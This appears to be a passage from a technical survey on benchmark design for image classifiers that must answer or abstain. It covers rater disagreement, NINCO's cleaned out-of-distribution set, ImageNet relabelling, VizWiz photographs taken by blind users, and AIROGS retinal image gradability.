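| Plankton | 12,280 | 10 | 24 | 93% |
| Turkeys and their injuries | 8,040 | 3 | 15 | 92% |
| Seafloor plants and animals | 4,867 | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Quality of MRI scans | 310 | 2 | 100 | 72% |
| Injuries to pigs' tails | 10,237 | 4 | 7 | 65% |

The agreement figures depend on the number of classes. With two classes, at least half of the answers always match the majority, so 72 per cent on the MRI scans is weaker agreement than it seems.

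Schmarje and colleagues tested 20 ways of improving incomplete or unreliable labels, then trained a fixed network on the results. Median accuracy rose from about 55 per cent, with labels for only some of the images, to 69 per cent with one answer for every image. Collecting up to ten answers per image raised it only to about 72 per cent. They conclude that one answer isn't enough, which is right for matching the distribution of answers, but three points of accuracy is a small gain for up to ten times as many answers. With the most answers per image, none of the special methods beat simply training on the averaged answers.

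The benchmark paper uses "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms, because one often can't tell whether a rater made a mistake or the picture was unclear. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts disagreement, whatever caused it.

### How many raters does an image need?

The number of answers needed per image depends on whether the researcher wants to adjust a model or describe how people label a single picture. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested methods that adjust a trained model's confidence, using between 1 and 50 of the CIFAR-10H answers for each image. The methods that used the distribution of answers improved little beyond five answers per image. Errors in individual distributions matter less when adjusting a model because the adjustment draws on many images at once.

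Five answers are weak evidence about any single image. The formula that gave VisAlign its 134 raters divides by one less than the number of raters. For a share of 60 per cent, it gives a margin of 2√(0.24/50), or about 14 points, with 51 raters and 2√(0.24/4), or about 49 points, with five. A designer therefore needs far more raters to decide whether a particular picture belongs in an uncertain group than a developer needs to improve a model's calibration.

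Fewer raters can be enough if each one gives more information. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) had raters give probabilities instead of choosing one class. Models trained on these answers from a few raters did at least as well as models trained on CIFAR-10H labels, and better on most measures.

More raters won't remove every tie. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) collected 11 votes for each object, and 22 for some, and still found objects with two equally popular labels. Some were tied between similar classes, such as "person" and "rider", while others were small, partly hidden or in poor-quality images.

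### Can a vision-language model stand in for the raters?

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, could make such surveys much cheaper if they reproduced people's disagreement. The evidence so far is indirect and mostly discouraging. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared how models and people judge whether a statement fits a written description or the matching picture. The models were less accurate with pictures than with descriptions, and their answers were further from the distribution of human answers. Their uncertainty was only weakly related to people's.

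*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a different measure. On four of five labelling tasks, the model it tested agreed with individual raters about as often as they agreed with one another. A model can do that without representing any disagreement. On the 60/40 picture, two random raters agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers "cat" agrees with a random rater 60 per cent of the time.

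## NINCO: checking that images meant to be declined contain no listed class

CIFAR-10H has no pictures that a classifier should decline. Benchmark designers who want such pictures usually take them from another dataset. They pick categories whose names are not on the class list and assume that none of the pictures shows a listed class. Most research on detecting such pictures, known as out-of-distribution detection, relies on this shortcut.

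Assuming that images meant to be declined contain no listed class is risky for ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes include things as common as plates, poles and oranges. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this assumption by looking at the pictures. They count an image as out-of-class only if no listed object appears in it, even in the background.

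They found that the shortcut fails in two ways. Sometimes the borrowed category is a listed class under another name, as when a set of scenes includes "hayfield" and ImageNet lists "hay". In other cases the category is harmless but a particular picture isn't. A photograph of the sky may have a plane in it, and pictures in the texture category "striped" often show a zebra. (VisAlign's designers guarded against this by looking at every picture.)

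Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each set and left out the unclear ones, which made up at most 6.7 per cent of any sample.

| Set of supposedly out-of-class images | Source | Share showing a listed object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
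| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | An earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| Textures, four categories removed | The same patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

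ImageNet-21K, the full collection, has about 21,800 classes. Removing the 1,000 listed classes still leaves many that overlap with them. For example, "king vulture" is a separate class, even though "vulture" is a listed one.

With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about 5 points, so chance can't explain the high figures. Checking category names achieves little, as the two Textures rows show. Earlier researchers had removed four patterns, such as "honeycombed", that matched listed classes, but a fifth of the remaining pictures still showed a listed object. The share was much lower in OpenImage-O, whose designers had people judge the images themselves.

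### What a perfect model is charged with

Researchers usually score these sets by the false-acceptance rate, the share of images meant to be declined that a model classifies instead. They first set the confidence threshold so that the model accepts 95 per cent of ordinary images of listed classes.

Suppose a must-abstain set has 1,000 images, and 300 of them show a listed object. A perfect model names the object in those 300 and declines the other 700. A weaker model misses the object in 150 of the 300 and also answers 70 of the 700.

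| | Perfect model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the 300 images with a listed object | 300 | 150 |
| Answers on the 700 images without one | 0 | 70 |
| False-acceptance rate on the whole set | 300/1,000 = 30% | 220/1,000 = 22% |
| False-acceptance rate on the 700 | 0% | 10% |

The perfect model is charged with a rate of 30 per cent for 300 correct answers, and it ranks below the weaker one. In general, if a share *s* of the set shows listed objects, and the model answers a share *a* of those images and a share *f* of the rest, the measured rate is

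*sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

When *f* is 0, the rate is still *sa*. At the usual threshold, a model might also decline 5 per cent of the 300, which would lower the rate to 28.5 per cent. On Places, a model that recognised every listed object would be counted wrong on about 60 per cent of the images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show the same reversal with real networks. One of their photographs shows a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges in the background. A vision transformer (ViT) confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a false acceptance. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, guessed "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was low enough to fall below the threshold, so this counted as a correct rejection.

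They then removed the images with listed objects from their samples and scored the ViT again. On Species, the false-acceptance rate fell by 25.6 points with the highest softmax probability as the confidence score, and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated sets had therefore made both methods look worse than they were, especially the better one. Over 85 per cent of one strong detector's supposed false acceptances on Species were pictures that contained a listed object.

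### Building NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 out-of-class categories, 35 of which come from Species, one of the most contaminated sources.

The authors first decided whether each category was outside ImageNet's classes. A class often has several names, and they rejected any category that fitted even one of them. The orangutan class, for example, lists both the scientific name of the Bornean species and plain "orangutan", so a Sumatran orangutan can't count as out-of-class. The northern elephant seal was acceptable because it lacks the external ears of sea lions, which are a listed class.

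They then looked at every picture in the chosen categories. Because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind, their screen showed the five that a ViT considered most likely for each picture. They removed a picture if a listed object was even partly visible, if they couldn't tell whether one was, or if the out-of-class object was missing. The last rule mostly excluded pictures of animal tracks or remains.

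Like the bird-or-bicycle contest, NINCO leaves out doubtful pictures instead of putting them in an uncertain group. The authors inspected the pictures themselves and researched difficult cases, which online workers would have had little reason to do. The weak point is the list of five suggestions, which makes the inspectors more likely to notice objects that a current model recognises. Any object from a listed class that both the model and the inspectors overlooked will still be in the set.

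Many of NINCO's categories are close to a listed class. Even the best detector tested accepted 98 per cent of Galápagos fur seals, which models often mistake for sea lions, and 84 per cent of donuts, which they mistake for bagels. The fur seal pictures evidently contain enough information to tell the animal from a sea lion, because another ViT, trained on a list that included "fur seal", gave that answer for 92 per cent of them.

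### How the ranking changed

For the same pretrained ViT, ViM was the best method on the older sets. It combines the network's class scores with a measure of how unusual the picture's features are. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was best, and relative Mahalanobis, a variant that also considers the distance from the training data as a whole, rose from sixth to second. When Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the softmax method and compared networks, a ConvNeXt overtook on NINCO the transformers that had led on the older sets.

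Contamination is only one possible cause of these changes in rank, because NINCO also has different and often harder categories. Comparing the same samples before and after cleaning gives better evidence of contamination's effect. The changes in rank do show that conclusions from the older sets don't carry over to a clean one.

No method won with every network either. These are average false-acceptance rates on NINCO for two pretrained networks:

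| Method | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 42.4% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| Highest softmax probability | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 51.8% |

Nearest neighbours is the worst of these five methods with both networks, although it was the best on VisAlign's must-abstain images when the networks were trained from scratch. The averages give each category equal weight, so one of the 31 horse hoof clam pictures counts for more than five of the 176 pictures of the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander.

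Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black, plain white and random noise, that should clearly be declined. They suggest that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10 per cent of the images. ViM with the ViT accepted every white image, and Mahalanobis with the ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey one. A camera with a covered lens could produce such pictures, so a good average on NINCO isn't enough to show that a detector is safe to use.

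Researchers were still using NINCO in 2025. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists it beside ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set, which contains 31,807 images in 637 categories.

### Must-classify images with nothing to classify

The opposite error is a must-classify image that shows no listed class. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet test pictures, covering 625 classes, and found many such errors. They left out most wild animals because people without specialist knowledge can't label them reliably.

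Trained annotators marked every listed object in each picture, or recorded that there was none. The results divide as follows:

| What the annotators found | Share of images |
|---|---|
| One listed class, the same as the original label | 51.8% |
| One listed class, different from the original label | 6.1% |
| Several listed classes, including the original label | 34.4% |
| Several listed classes, without the original label | 3.5% |
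| No listed class | 4.3% |

Only about half of the pictures fit the usual assumption that an image has one correct class, which its label gives. The original benchmark requires an answer for the 1,345 pictures with no listed class, although it would be right to abstain.

Kisel and colleagues used the new labels to score several vision-language models. They tested most of these models twice, once giving the model all 1,000 class names and once letting it answer freely, and kept the better result. In both tests, they matched the model's answer to the nearest class name. The table compares these models with SigLIP 2, which matches pictures to written class names, and EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels.

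| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, trailed EVA-02 by 13.7 points on the original labels and by 7.7 on the new ones. Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent weakness of vision-language models comes from bad labels and poor test procedures.

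Part of the gain comes from easier scoring. Any of a picture's labels counts as correct, and if it has none, every answer does, which adds as much as 4.3 points to a model's gain. But this has little effect on the comparison between models. Without the pictures that have no label, GPT-4o's new score would be 81.6 per cent and EVA-02's 89.6, a gap of 8 points.

A benchmark with an abstention option could have used the 1,345 pictures with no listed class as a group that models must decline. The models' behaviour suggests that this would have been informative. When Kisel and colleagues told the models to choose from the 1,000 listed names, the models sometimes gave a name that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o did so on 5.3 per cent of all pictures but 16.4 per cent of those with no listed class, and Qwen3-VL did so on 10.5 and 24.2 per cent. The paper calls these answers hallucinations, but some may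 be correct names for things that the list leaves out, such as a seagull. Matching the answers to the nearest listed class hides this.

The new labels contain mistakes too. In a second round, annotators reviewed the pictures whose new labels left out the original one. They saw suggested labels, including GPT-4o's answer, without being told where each came from. Where GPT-4o's answer differed from a new single label, they judged that label completely wrong in 50.6 per cent of cases. After this review, GPT-4o's accuracy on the single-label pictures rose from 34 to 55 per cent, but this isn't an independent measure of its ability, because the annotators had seen its answers.

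### Weasels and ferrets

An expert had already relabelled the pictures in four of the excluded animal classes: weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. More than half of the "weasel" pictures were wrong, and only about a third of the "polecat" pictures showed the European polecat. Almost none of the "black-footed ferret" pictures showed that rare wild species; they showed domestic ferrets instead.

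Kisel and colleagues renamed the last class "domestic ferret", so its pictures belong in the must-classify group. Under the old name, a strict designer would have had to move nearly all of the same pictures to the must-abstain group.

On 159 pictures with expert labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64 to 84 per cent and EVA-02's from 74 to 80 per cent. But the share of domestic ferrets that EVA-02 recognised fell from 74 to 60 per cent. Kisel and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet had learned its labelling errors.

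Even an expert may not be able to label every image with certainty. Domestic ferrets descend from polecats and can interbreed with them, and people often tell them apart by whether the background is a home or the wild, so a close-up with no background might belong in an uncertain group.

### Rejecting whatever the model would get wrong

NINCO's definition covers only pictures with no listed object, so it doesn't determine whether a model should accept or reject a sketch of a listed animal or a photograph taken in unusual conditions. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that models should accept all such pictures, because a good classifier should handle changes in style. Other researchers have treated them all as pictures to reject.

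Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose a rule that depends on the model. If *f*(*x*) is the class that the model would give to picture *x*, and *y* is the true class, then the model should

- answer if *f*(*x*) = *y*
- abstain if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*.

Out-of-class pictures always fall under the second condition, because no listed name is correct for them. Ordinary photographs that the model would misclassify also fall under it.

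They argue that the purpose of abstaining is to prevent wrong answers. Accepting every sketch lets errors through, while rejecting every sketch discards correct answers, and the number of each depends on the model. On ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, a standard ResNet50 classified about 36.2 per cent of the pictures correctly. A version of the same design trained by CLIP, a method that learns from pictures and their captions, classified about 60.6 per cent correctly. Of 100 typical renditions, the first model should therefore decline about 64 and the second about 39, whereas VisAlign would require both to decline all 100.

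Averly and Chao tested five detection methods, and none was best overall. The highest softmax probability, the oldest and simplest method, was best at catching misclassified ordinary photographs with every network, and generally best for pictures in changed styles. This makes sense, since the score is trained to separate the listed classes. For out-of-class pictures, the best method depended on the network.

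The out-of-class results are less reliable than the others. They come from eight sets, and in each of five (Places, Textures, ImageNet-O and the two parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark), at least a fifth of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected contained listed objects. Averly and Chao treated every picture in these sets as one to reject. If a model had correctly named a zebra in a "striped" picture, they would have counted its answer as an error, even though it met their condition for answering.

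*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) supports Averly and Chao's concern about discarding correct answers. None of the seven detection methods it tested could reject a large share of out-of-class pictures without rejecting many pictures in changed styles that the model had classified correctly. *TrustLoRA* (2025) has a similar goal to Averly and Chao's, accepting only correctly classified pictures of known classes.

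The rule suits someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know when to trust it. It also does not penalize a classifier trained only on side views for declining a zebra seen from above, if the classifier would have misclassified the zebra.

The drawback is that each model has its own must-abstain group. The six-animal classifier should decline the truck, the patch of stripes and the smear, but another classifier that happened to guess "zebra" for the smear should decline only the truck and the patch of stripes.

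Scores for declining are therefore hard to compare between models. If ResNet50 declined exactly the 64 renditions it would get wrong, it would have a perfect score. If the CLIP model answered 61 renditions correctly but declined only 30 of the other 39, its score would be worse, even though it gave 25 more correct answers. Readers need each model's accuracy to see this difference, and Averly and Chao report it alongside the detection results. A fixed set such as NINCO is better for comparing models on out-of-class pictures, while the model-specific rule is better for choosing a threshold for a model already in use.

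## VizWiz: asking whether a blind photographer's picture can be recognised at all

NINCO's inspectors threw out a picture if they couldn't tell whether it showed a listed object. The VizWiz collections keep pictures that nobody can make out, and record how many people couldn't recognise each one.

VizWiz was a phone app, released in May 2011, for blind people who wanted to know what was in front of them. The user took a photograph, usually recorded a spoken question about it, and waited nearly two minutes for a stranger's reply. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li et al., 2018) reports that 11,045 people sent in 72,205 questions over four years. The researchers published 31,173 of these, leaving out questions from users who hadn't agreed to share them and questions whose pictures might identify someone. The photographers couldn't check their own pictures, so blur, bad lighting, objects partly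 out of frame and fingers over the lens are common.

### Five people and a button

In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) showed each of 39,181 VizWiz pictures to five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker either described the picture in a sentence or clicked a button to say that its quality was too poor for its content to be recognised. The worker then ticked any flaws from a list. A label counted if at least two workers chose it, and by that rule 14.8 per cent of the pictures were unrecognisable.

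| Label | What the worker had to judge | Share of all pictures | Share of these that were unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Are parts of necessary items missing? | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | Is the picture blurry? | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Rotation | Does it need turning? | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Dark | Is it too dark? | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Bright | Is it too bright? | 5.3% | just over 40% |
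| Obstruction | Is a finger or other object in the way? | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No flaws | Is the picture free of quality issues? | 48.4% | 3.9% |

The last column's figures for framing and blur follow from the paper's other percentages. A further 0.8 per cent of pictures had some other flaw.

Workers used the same button for poor clarity and for too little visual evidence, so a vote for "unrecognisable" doesn't show which problem the picture had.

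The shares for "framing" and "no flaws" add up to 104 per cent because two workers can call a picture flawless while two others complain about its framing. Chiu and colleagues subtract the "no flaws" share from 100 and say that roughly half of the pictures have flaws. By their two-vote rule, however, at least 55.6 per cent do.

### How many votes make a picture unrecognisable?

Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, give the number of workers who clicked the button for each picture. None did for 68.5 per cent of the pictures, one for 16.7, two for 5.9, three for 3.6, four for 3.1 and all five for 2.2. The size of the unrecognisable group therefore depends heavily on the cutoff:

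| Votes required | Share unrecognisable | Approximate number of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 12,300 |
| 2 | 14.8% | 5,800 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 3,500 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 860 |

The strictest rule gives a group one-fourteenth the size of the loosest rule's group. The two-vote rule also rejects pictures more readily than it appears to. A picture that 31 per cent of all people would reject has an even chance of getting at least two of five votes for rejection, so the rule's boundary is roughly 31 per cent. A three-vote rule would put the boundary at 50 per cent, the cutoff that VisAlign uses when it scores Uncertain images.

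The workers disagreed about 29.3 per cent of the pictures. Two workers chosen at random would give the same verdict about 86 per cent of the time, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance, because workers described seven pictures in eight. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.38, compared with 0.80 for VisAlign's raters, although those raters chose among eleven answers rather than two.

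Some workers may have disagreed even when they could see a picture equally well, because the task didn't specify how much they had to recognise. One worker might write "a can on a counter" while another, who can't read the label, clicks the button. Clicking also filled in the description automatically, which saved the worker from writing at least eight words, so some single votes may come from impatience.

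The dataset keeps the vote counts, so a designer who wanted VisAlign's three groups could require an answer for pictures with no votes, require abstention for those with five, and treat the 11,500 or so in between as uncertain. The dataset's users, however, have mostly wanted a single cutoff. *Feedback is Needed for Retakes* (2022), which trains a program to tell blind users when to take another picture, keeps the cutoff at two votes. A later study of product photographs, described below, counts pictures with up to two votes as recognisable. The 2,300 or so pictures with exactly two votes are therefore unrecognisable in the first study and recognisable in the second.

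### A recognisable picture can still be the wrong picture

Most VizWiz users asked a question, and a picture can be recognisable without containing the answer. For example, a sharp photograph of the back of an envelope doesn't show who the letter is for. The workers who answered the questions could decline by replying "unsuitable image" if the quality was too poor, or "unanswerable" if the answer wasn't in the picture.

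Chiu and colleagues compared the labels for unrecognisable pictures with those for unanswerable questions. Overall, 28.7 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and among unrecognisable pictures the share was 58.7 per cent. About four in ten questions about unrecognisable pictures could still be answered. For example, someone who can't tell what a blurred object is may still see that it is green. Only 30.2 per cent of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable picture. Most of the rest were presumably unanswerable because the photographer had missed the relevant part of the object.

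A model may therefore need to answer one question about a picture and decline another about the same picture. For an image classifier, the question is always "which class is this?", so whether it should abstain can depend on the picture alone.

### VizWiz-Classification

In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (2023), Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari turned part of the collection into a test for ordinary classifiers. The test, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 pictures and uses 200 of ImageNet's classes.

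They searched the workers' captions for ImageNet class names to find candidate pictures. They dropped ambiguous names, such as "boxer", and classes that most people can't identify, such as particular dog breeds. A picture qualified if at least two of its five captions named a remaining class. Three workers who had passed a qualification test then ticked the classes they could see, and a class became a label if two of them ticked it. More than a third of the pictures have several labels, and a classifier is right if it names any of them.

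The caption rule removes most of the unrecognisable group, because a picture that four or five workers gave up on has at most one real caption and can't qualify. The remaining pictures must all be classified, with no credit for abstaining, and even the worst of them show something that several people could name.

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers. The most accurate was VOLO, a network trained only on the standard ImageNet classes:

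| Pictures | Number | VOLO's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test set | 50,000 | 87.0% |
| VizWiz, no flaws | 3,949 | 59.7% |
| VizWiz, at least one flaw | 5,193 | 51.8% |
| Blur | 2,528 | 56.9% |
| Dark | 287 | 55.4% |
| Framing | 3,755 | 54.7% |
| Bright | 320 | 53.1% |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 49.6% |
| Obstruction | 169 | 40.8% |

Across all 100 classifiers, accuracy was between 6.7 and 12.8 points lower on flawed pictures than on clean ones. VOLO's accuracy was 27 points lower on clean VizWiz pictures than on ImageNet, and another 8 points lower on flawed ones. Poor image quality therefore lowers accuracy less than the other differences between blind people's photographs and pictures on the web, such as clutter or an unusual angle.

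The 8-point gap is probably an underestimate, though. The clean and flawed groups add up to 9,142 pictures, but only 7,147 had quality labels, so the two-vote rule must have put at least 1,995 in both groups. If those shared pictures are midway in difficulty between the purely clean and the purely flawed ones, the real gap for VOLO is about 14 points.

Rotation was among the worst flaws for classifiers but the least harmful for people, who can tilt their heads. People couldn't recognise about 40 per cent of the dark pictures in the full collection, yet darkness reduced the classifiers' accuracy least of all the flaws. This doesn't show that classifiers handle dark pictures well, because the caption rule had already removed most of the ones people couldn't recognise, and only 287 dark pictures were left.

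### Natural flaws and artificial ones

VisAlign's designers applied artificial corruptions from ImageNet-C, but nobody chose the damage in a VizWiz picture.

Natural flaws tend to occur together, in combinations that a test applying one corruption at a time would never produce. The flawed pictures in VizWiz-Classification have about 1.6 flaws each on average. Even darkness and glare occur together nearly twice as often as they would by chance. Chiu and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that in a dark room, the phone's flash goes off without the photographer knowing and leaves a bright spot in a black scene.

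Designers also can't vary the severity of a natural blur, as they can with an artificial one, to find the point at which people stop recognising the object. The only available measure of its severity is how many of the five workers reported it.

The lack of a clean original matters most for the must-abstain group. VisAlign can check any answer against the clean photograph, but VizWiz labels come from people looking at the flawed picture. If none of them recognises the object, there is no recorded correct answer, so no one can tell whether a classifier that names it has detected details people missed or is guessing. The flawed picture may well contain enough information to identify the object. When Gurari and colleagues prepared the first VizWiz release, they removed 578 poor-quality pictures because they suspected that someone could enhance them and recover private details.

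Gains in accuracy on artificially damaged pictures carry over only partly to naturally flawed ones. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared 90 classifiers and found that each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C went with about 0.56 of a point on flawed VizWiz pictures, or 0.42 when they compared only blurred pictures. Classifiers specially trained for robustness did no better on the natural flaws than their ImageNet-C scores predicted, while those trained on more data did better than predicted.

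Chiu and colleagues tried five programs that rate image quality, including some trained on artificially distorted photographs, and none could separate recognisable from unrecognisable VizWiz pictures either. A network they trained on the workers' votes found 75 per cent of the unrecognisable pictures, though roughly a third of the pictures it flagged were recognisable. Its warnings could still save a blind user a two-minute wait, but would also lead to some needless retakes.

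### Vision-language models on VizWiz pictures

Blind people now often show such pictures to vision-language models instead of strangers. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. They identified the products themselves, searching online for matching packages when necessary, and dropped any picture they were still unsure about. To be correct, a caption had to give the right product, brand and variety.

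| Model | No flaws (729 pictures) | One flaw (460) | Several flaws (670) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. They scored almost perfectly on clean pictures, so they could usually identify the products. VOLO's accuracy doesn't show the same decline as flaws add up. It is 51.8 per cent when each flawed picture counts once but about 54.4 per cent when a picture counts once for every flaw, so VOLO tended to do slightly better on pictures with more flaws. The caption rule may explain this, if badly damaged pictures qualified only when the object was very obvious.

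The wrong captions were often specific. Shown a blurred can of kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, with a brand name, and Molmo described turkey chili. A blind user has no easy way to catch such errors. One person Garg and colleagues surveyed had been told that canned pears were peaches, which her husband is very allergic to. But their test can't show whether the models would have declined if allowed to, because the instructions called for specific details and discouraged vague language.

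The best recent evidence on abstention comes from the unanswerable questions. The VizWiz competition treats predicting which questions are unanswerable as a separate task. According to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026), the competition recommends scoring by average precision, which measures how well a system ranks the questions without requiring it to choose a cutoff. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision to answer or abstain, using nine open models and 512 VizWiz questions, of which 166 were unanswerable.

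The study examined visual contrastive decoding, a technique meant to stop models from inventing things. The technique runs the model on the real picture and on a distorted copy, then favours words that the real picture makes more likely. This discourages abstention, because a model told that it may answer "unknown" is usually more likely to do so for the distorted copy, and the technique therefore makes that answer less likely.

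Suppose the instruction raises the score of "unknown", relative to a specific answer, by 2 for the real picture and by 3 for the copy. At the usual strength, the technique doubles the first number and subtracts the second, so the instruction adds only 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. If the instruction is given only for the real picture, it adds 4, and the model then abstains far too often. Zhang and colleagues calculate the contrast between the two pictures without the instruction, then add the instruction's effect on the real picture once, so the instruction adds 2.

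They give credit only for correct answers and for abstaining on unanswerable questions. Always abstaining would score 166/512, or 32 per cent. Two versions of their method beat the best existing alternative for each model by an average of 7.4 and 8.4 points. Both also beat ordinary contrastive decoding when abstaining scored zero and a wrong answer lost 1, 10 or 100 points, so the gain doesn't depend on rewarding abstention. How often these models abstain evidently depends on the instructions and the decoding method as well as on what they can detect in the picture.

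Models in everyday use also decline questions they could have answered. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept diaries of using an app built on a multimodal large language model. Of 549 questions the researchers judged answerable, the app answered 56.6 per cent correctly and 14.4 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 10.8 per cent. Most of the others got partly correct answers. The pictures were new ones from the users themselves, not from the VizWiz set. Whether the app abstained seemed to depend partly on how the person phrased the request.

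## AIROGS: retinal photographs too poor to grade

VizWiz relied on untrained online workers, but eye-screening programmes use trained graders. A grader examines a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and decides whether it shows signs of a particular disease. If the photograph doesn't contain enough information to decide, the grader marks it "ungradable".

A patient whose photograph is ungradable may still have the disease, so someone has to follow up. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* explains that established programmes refer these patients to an eye department, as they do patients with signs of sight-threatening disease. A clinic can also take another photograph. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a primary-care service that did this after giving patients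 drops to widen their pupils.

### Ungradable for what?

Graders look at general properties such as focus, brightness, stray marks and which part of the retina is in view, according to *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*. But the details that must be visible depend on the disease. Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, can first show as tiny bleeds. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* therefore counts a photograph as gradable only if small bleeds would be visible, especially near the centre of the retina, and at least 80 per cent of the image is usable.

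Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and most of its visible signs are on or around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A photograph with a sharp disc and a blurred centre could be gradable for glaucoma but ungradable for diabetic retinopathy.

Professionals also disagree about gradability. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites kappas of 0.58 to 0.64 between retinal specialists in earlier studies, and 0.83 in one study with more ungradable images. Most are well above the 0.38 for VizWiz's workers, but far from perfect agreement.

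### How AIROGS labelled its photographs

AIROGS, a 2022 contest, asked for programs that could detect glaucoma and also recognise ungradable photographs. Its dataset has 112,732 photographs of 60,071 patients, taken at 500 centres in the United States to screen for diabetic retinopathy (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, *AIROGS*, 2023).

The organisers tested 90 experienced ophthalmologists and optometrists on 110 photographs of optic nerves, and 30 passed. Two of these graders independently gave each eye one of three labels:

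- referable glaucoma, if they saw signs that they expected to go with a loss of vision in part of the visual field
- no referable glaucoma, if they expected no such loss, even if the eye had another disease
- ungradable, if they couldn't see enough to choose between the other two.

If the graders disagreed, a glaucoma specialist who had scored at least 95 per cent on the same test chose the final label. AIROGS therefore has no uncertain group. The specialist settled disagreements about whether the eye had glaucoma (class confusion) and about whether anyone could tell (recognisability uncertainty), and the published labels don't show which images were disputed.

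The organisers also kept checking the graders and removed any whose sensitivity fell below 80 per cent or specificity below 95 per cent. Twenty remained. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a grader or program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. Marking a photograph ungradable lowered one of these scores if the final label was a diagnosis, so graders had a reason not to abstain too readily. VizWiz's workers, by contrast, could save effort by giving up.

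Camera operators took three photographs of each eye. A grader who marked the first ungradable saw the second, and then the third if the second was also ungradable. The dataset includes an ungradable photograph only if the eye had no gradable one. Its must-abstain group therefore leaves out many photographs spoiled by ordinary accidents, such as a blink, that a second attempt would fix.

| Label | Training photographs | Test photographs |
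|---|---|---|
| Referable glaucoma | 3,270 | 1,602 |
| No referable glaucoma | 98,172 | 8,134 |
| Ungradable | 0 | 1,554 |
| Total | 101,442 | 11,290 |

The organisers withheld ungradable photographs from training because they wanted programs that could recognise any kind of unusable input, including kinds absent from the training data. They also put extra ungradable photographs in the test set, where such photographs make up 13.8 per cent of images. The *AIROGS Challenge Report* (2022), published by the contest's host site, Grand Challenge, gives their share of all graded images as about 2 per cent.

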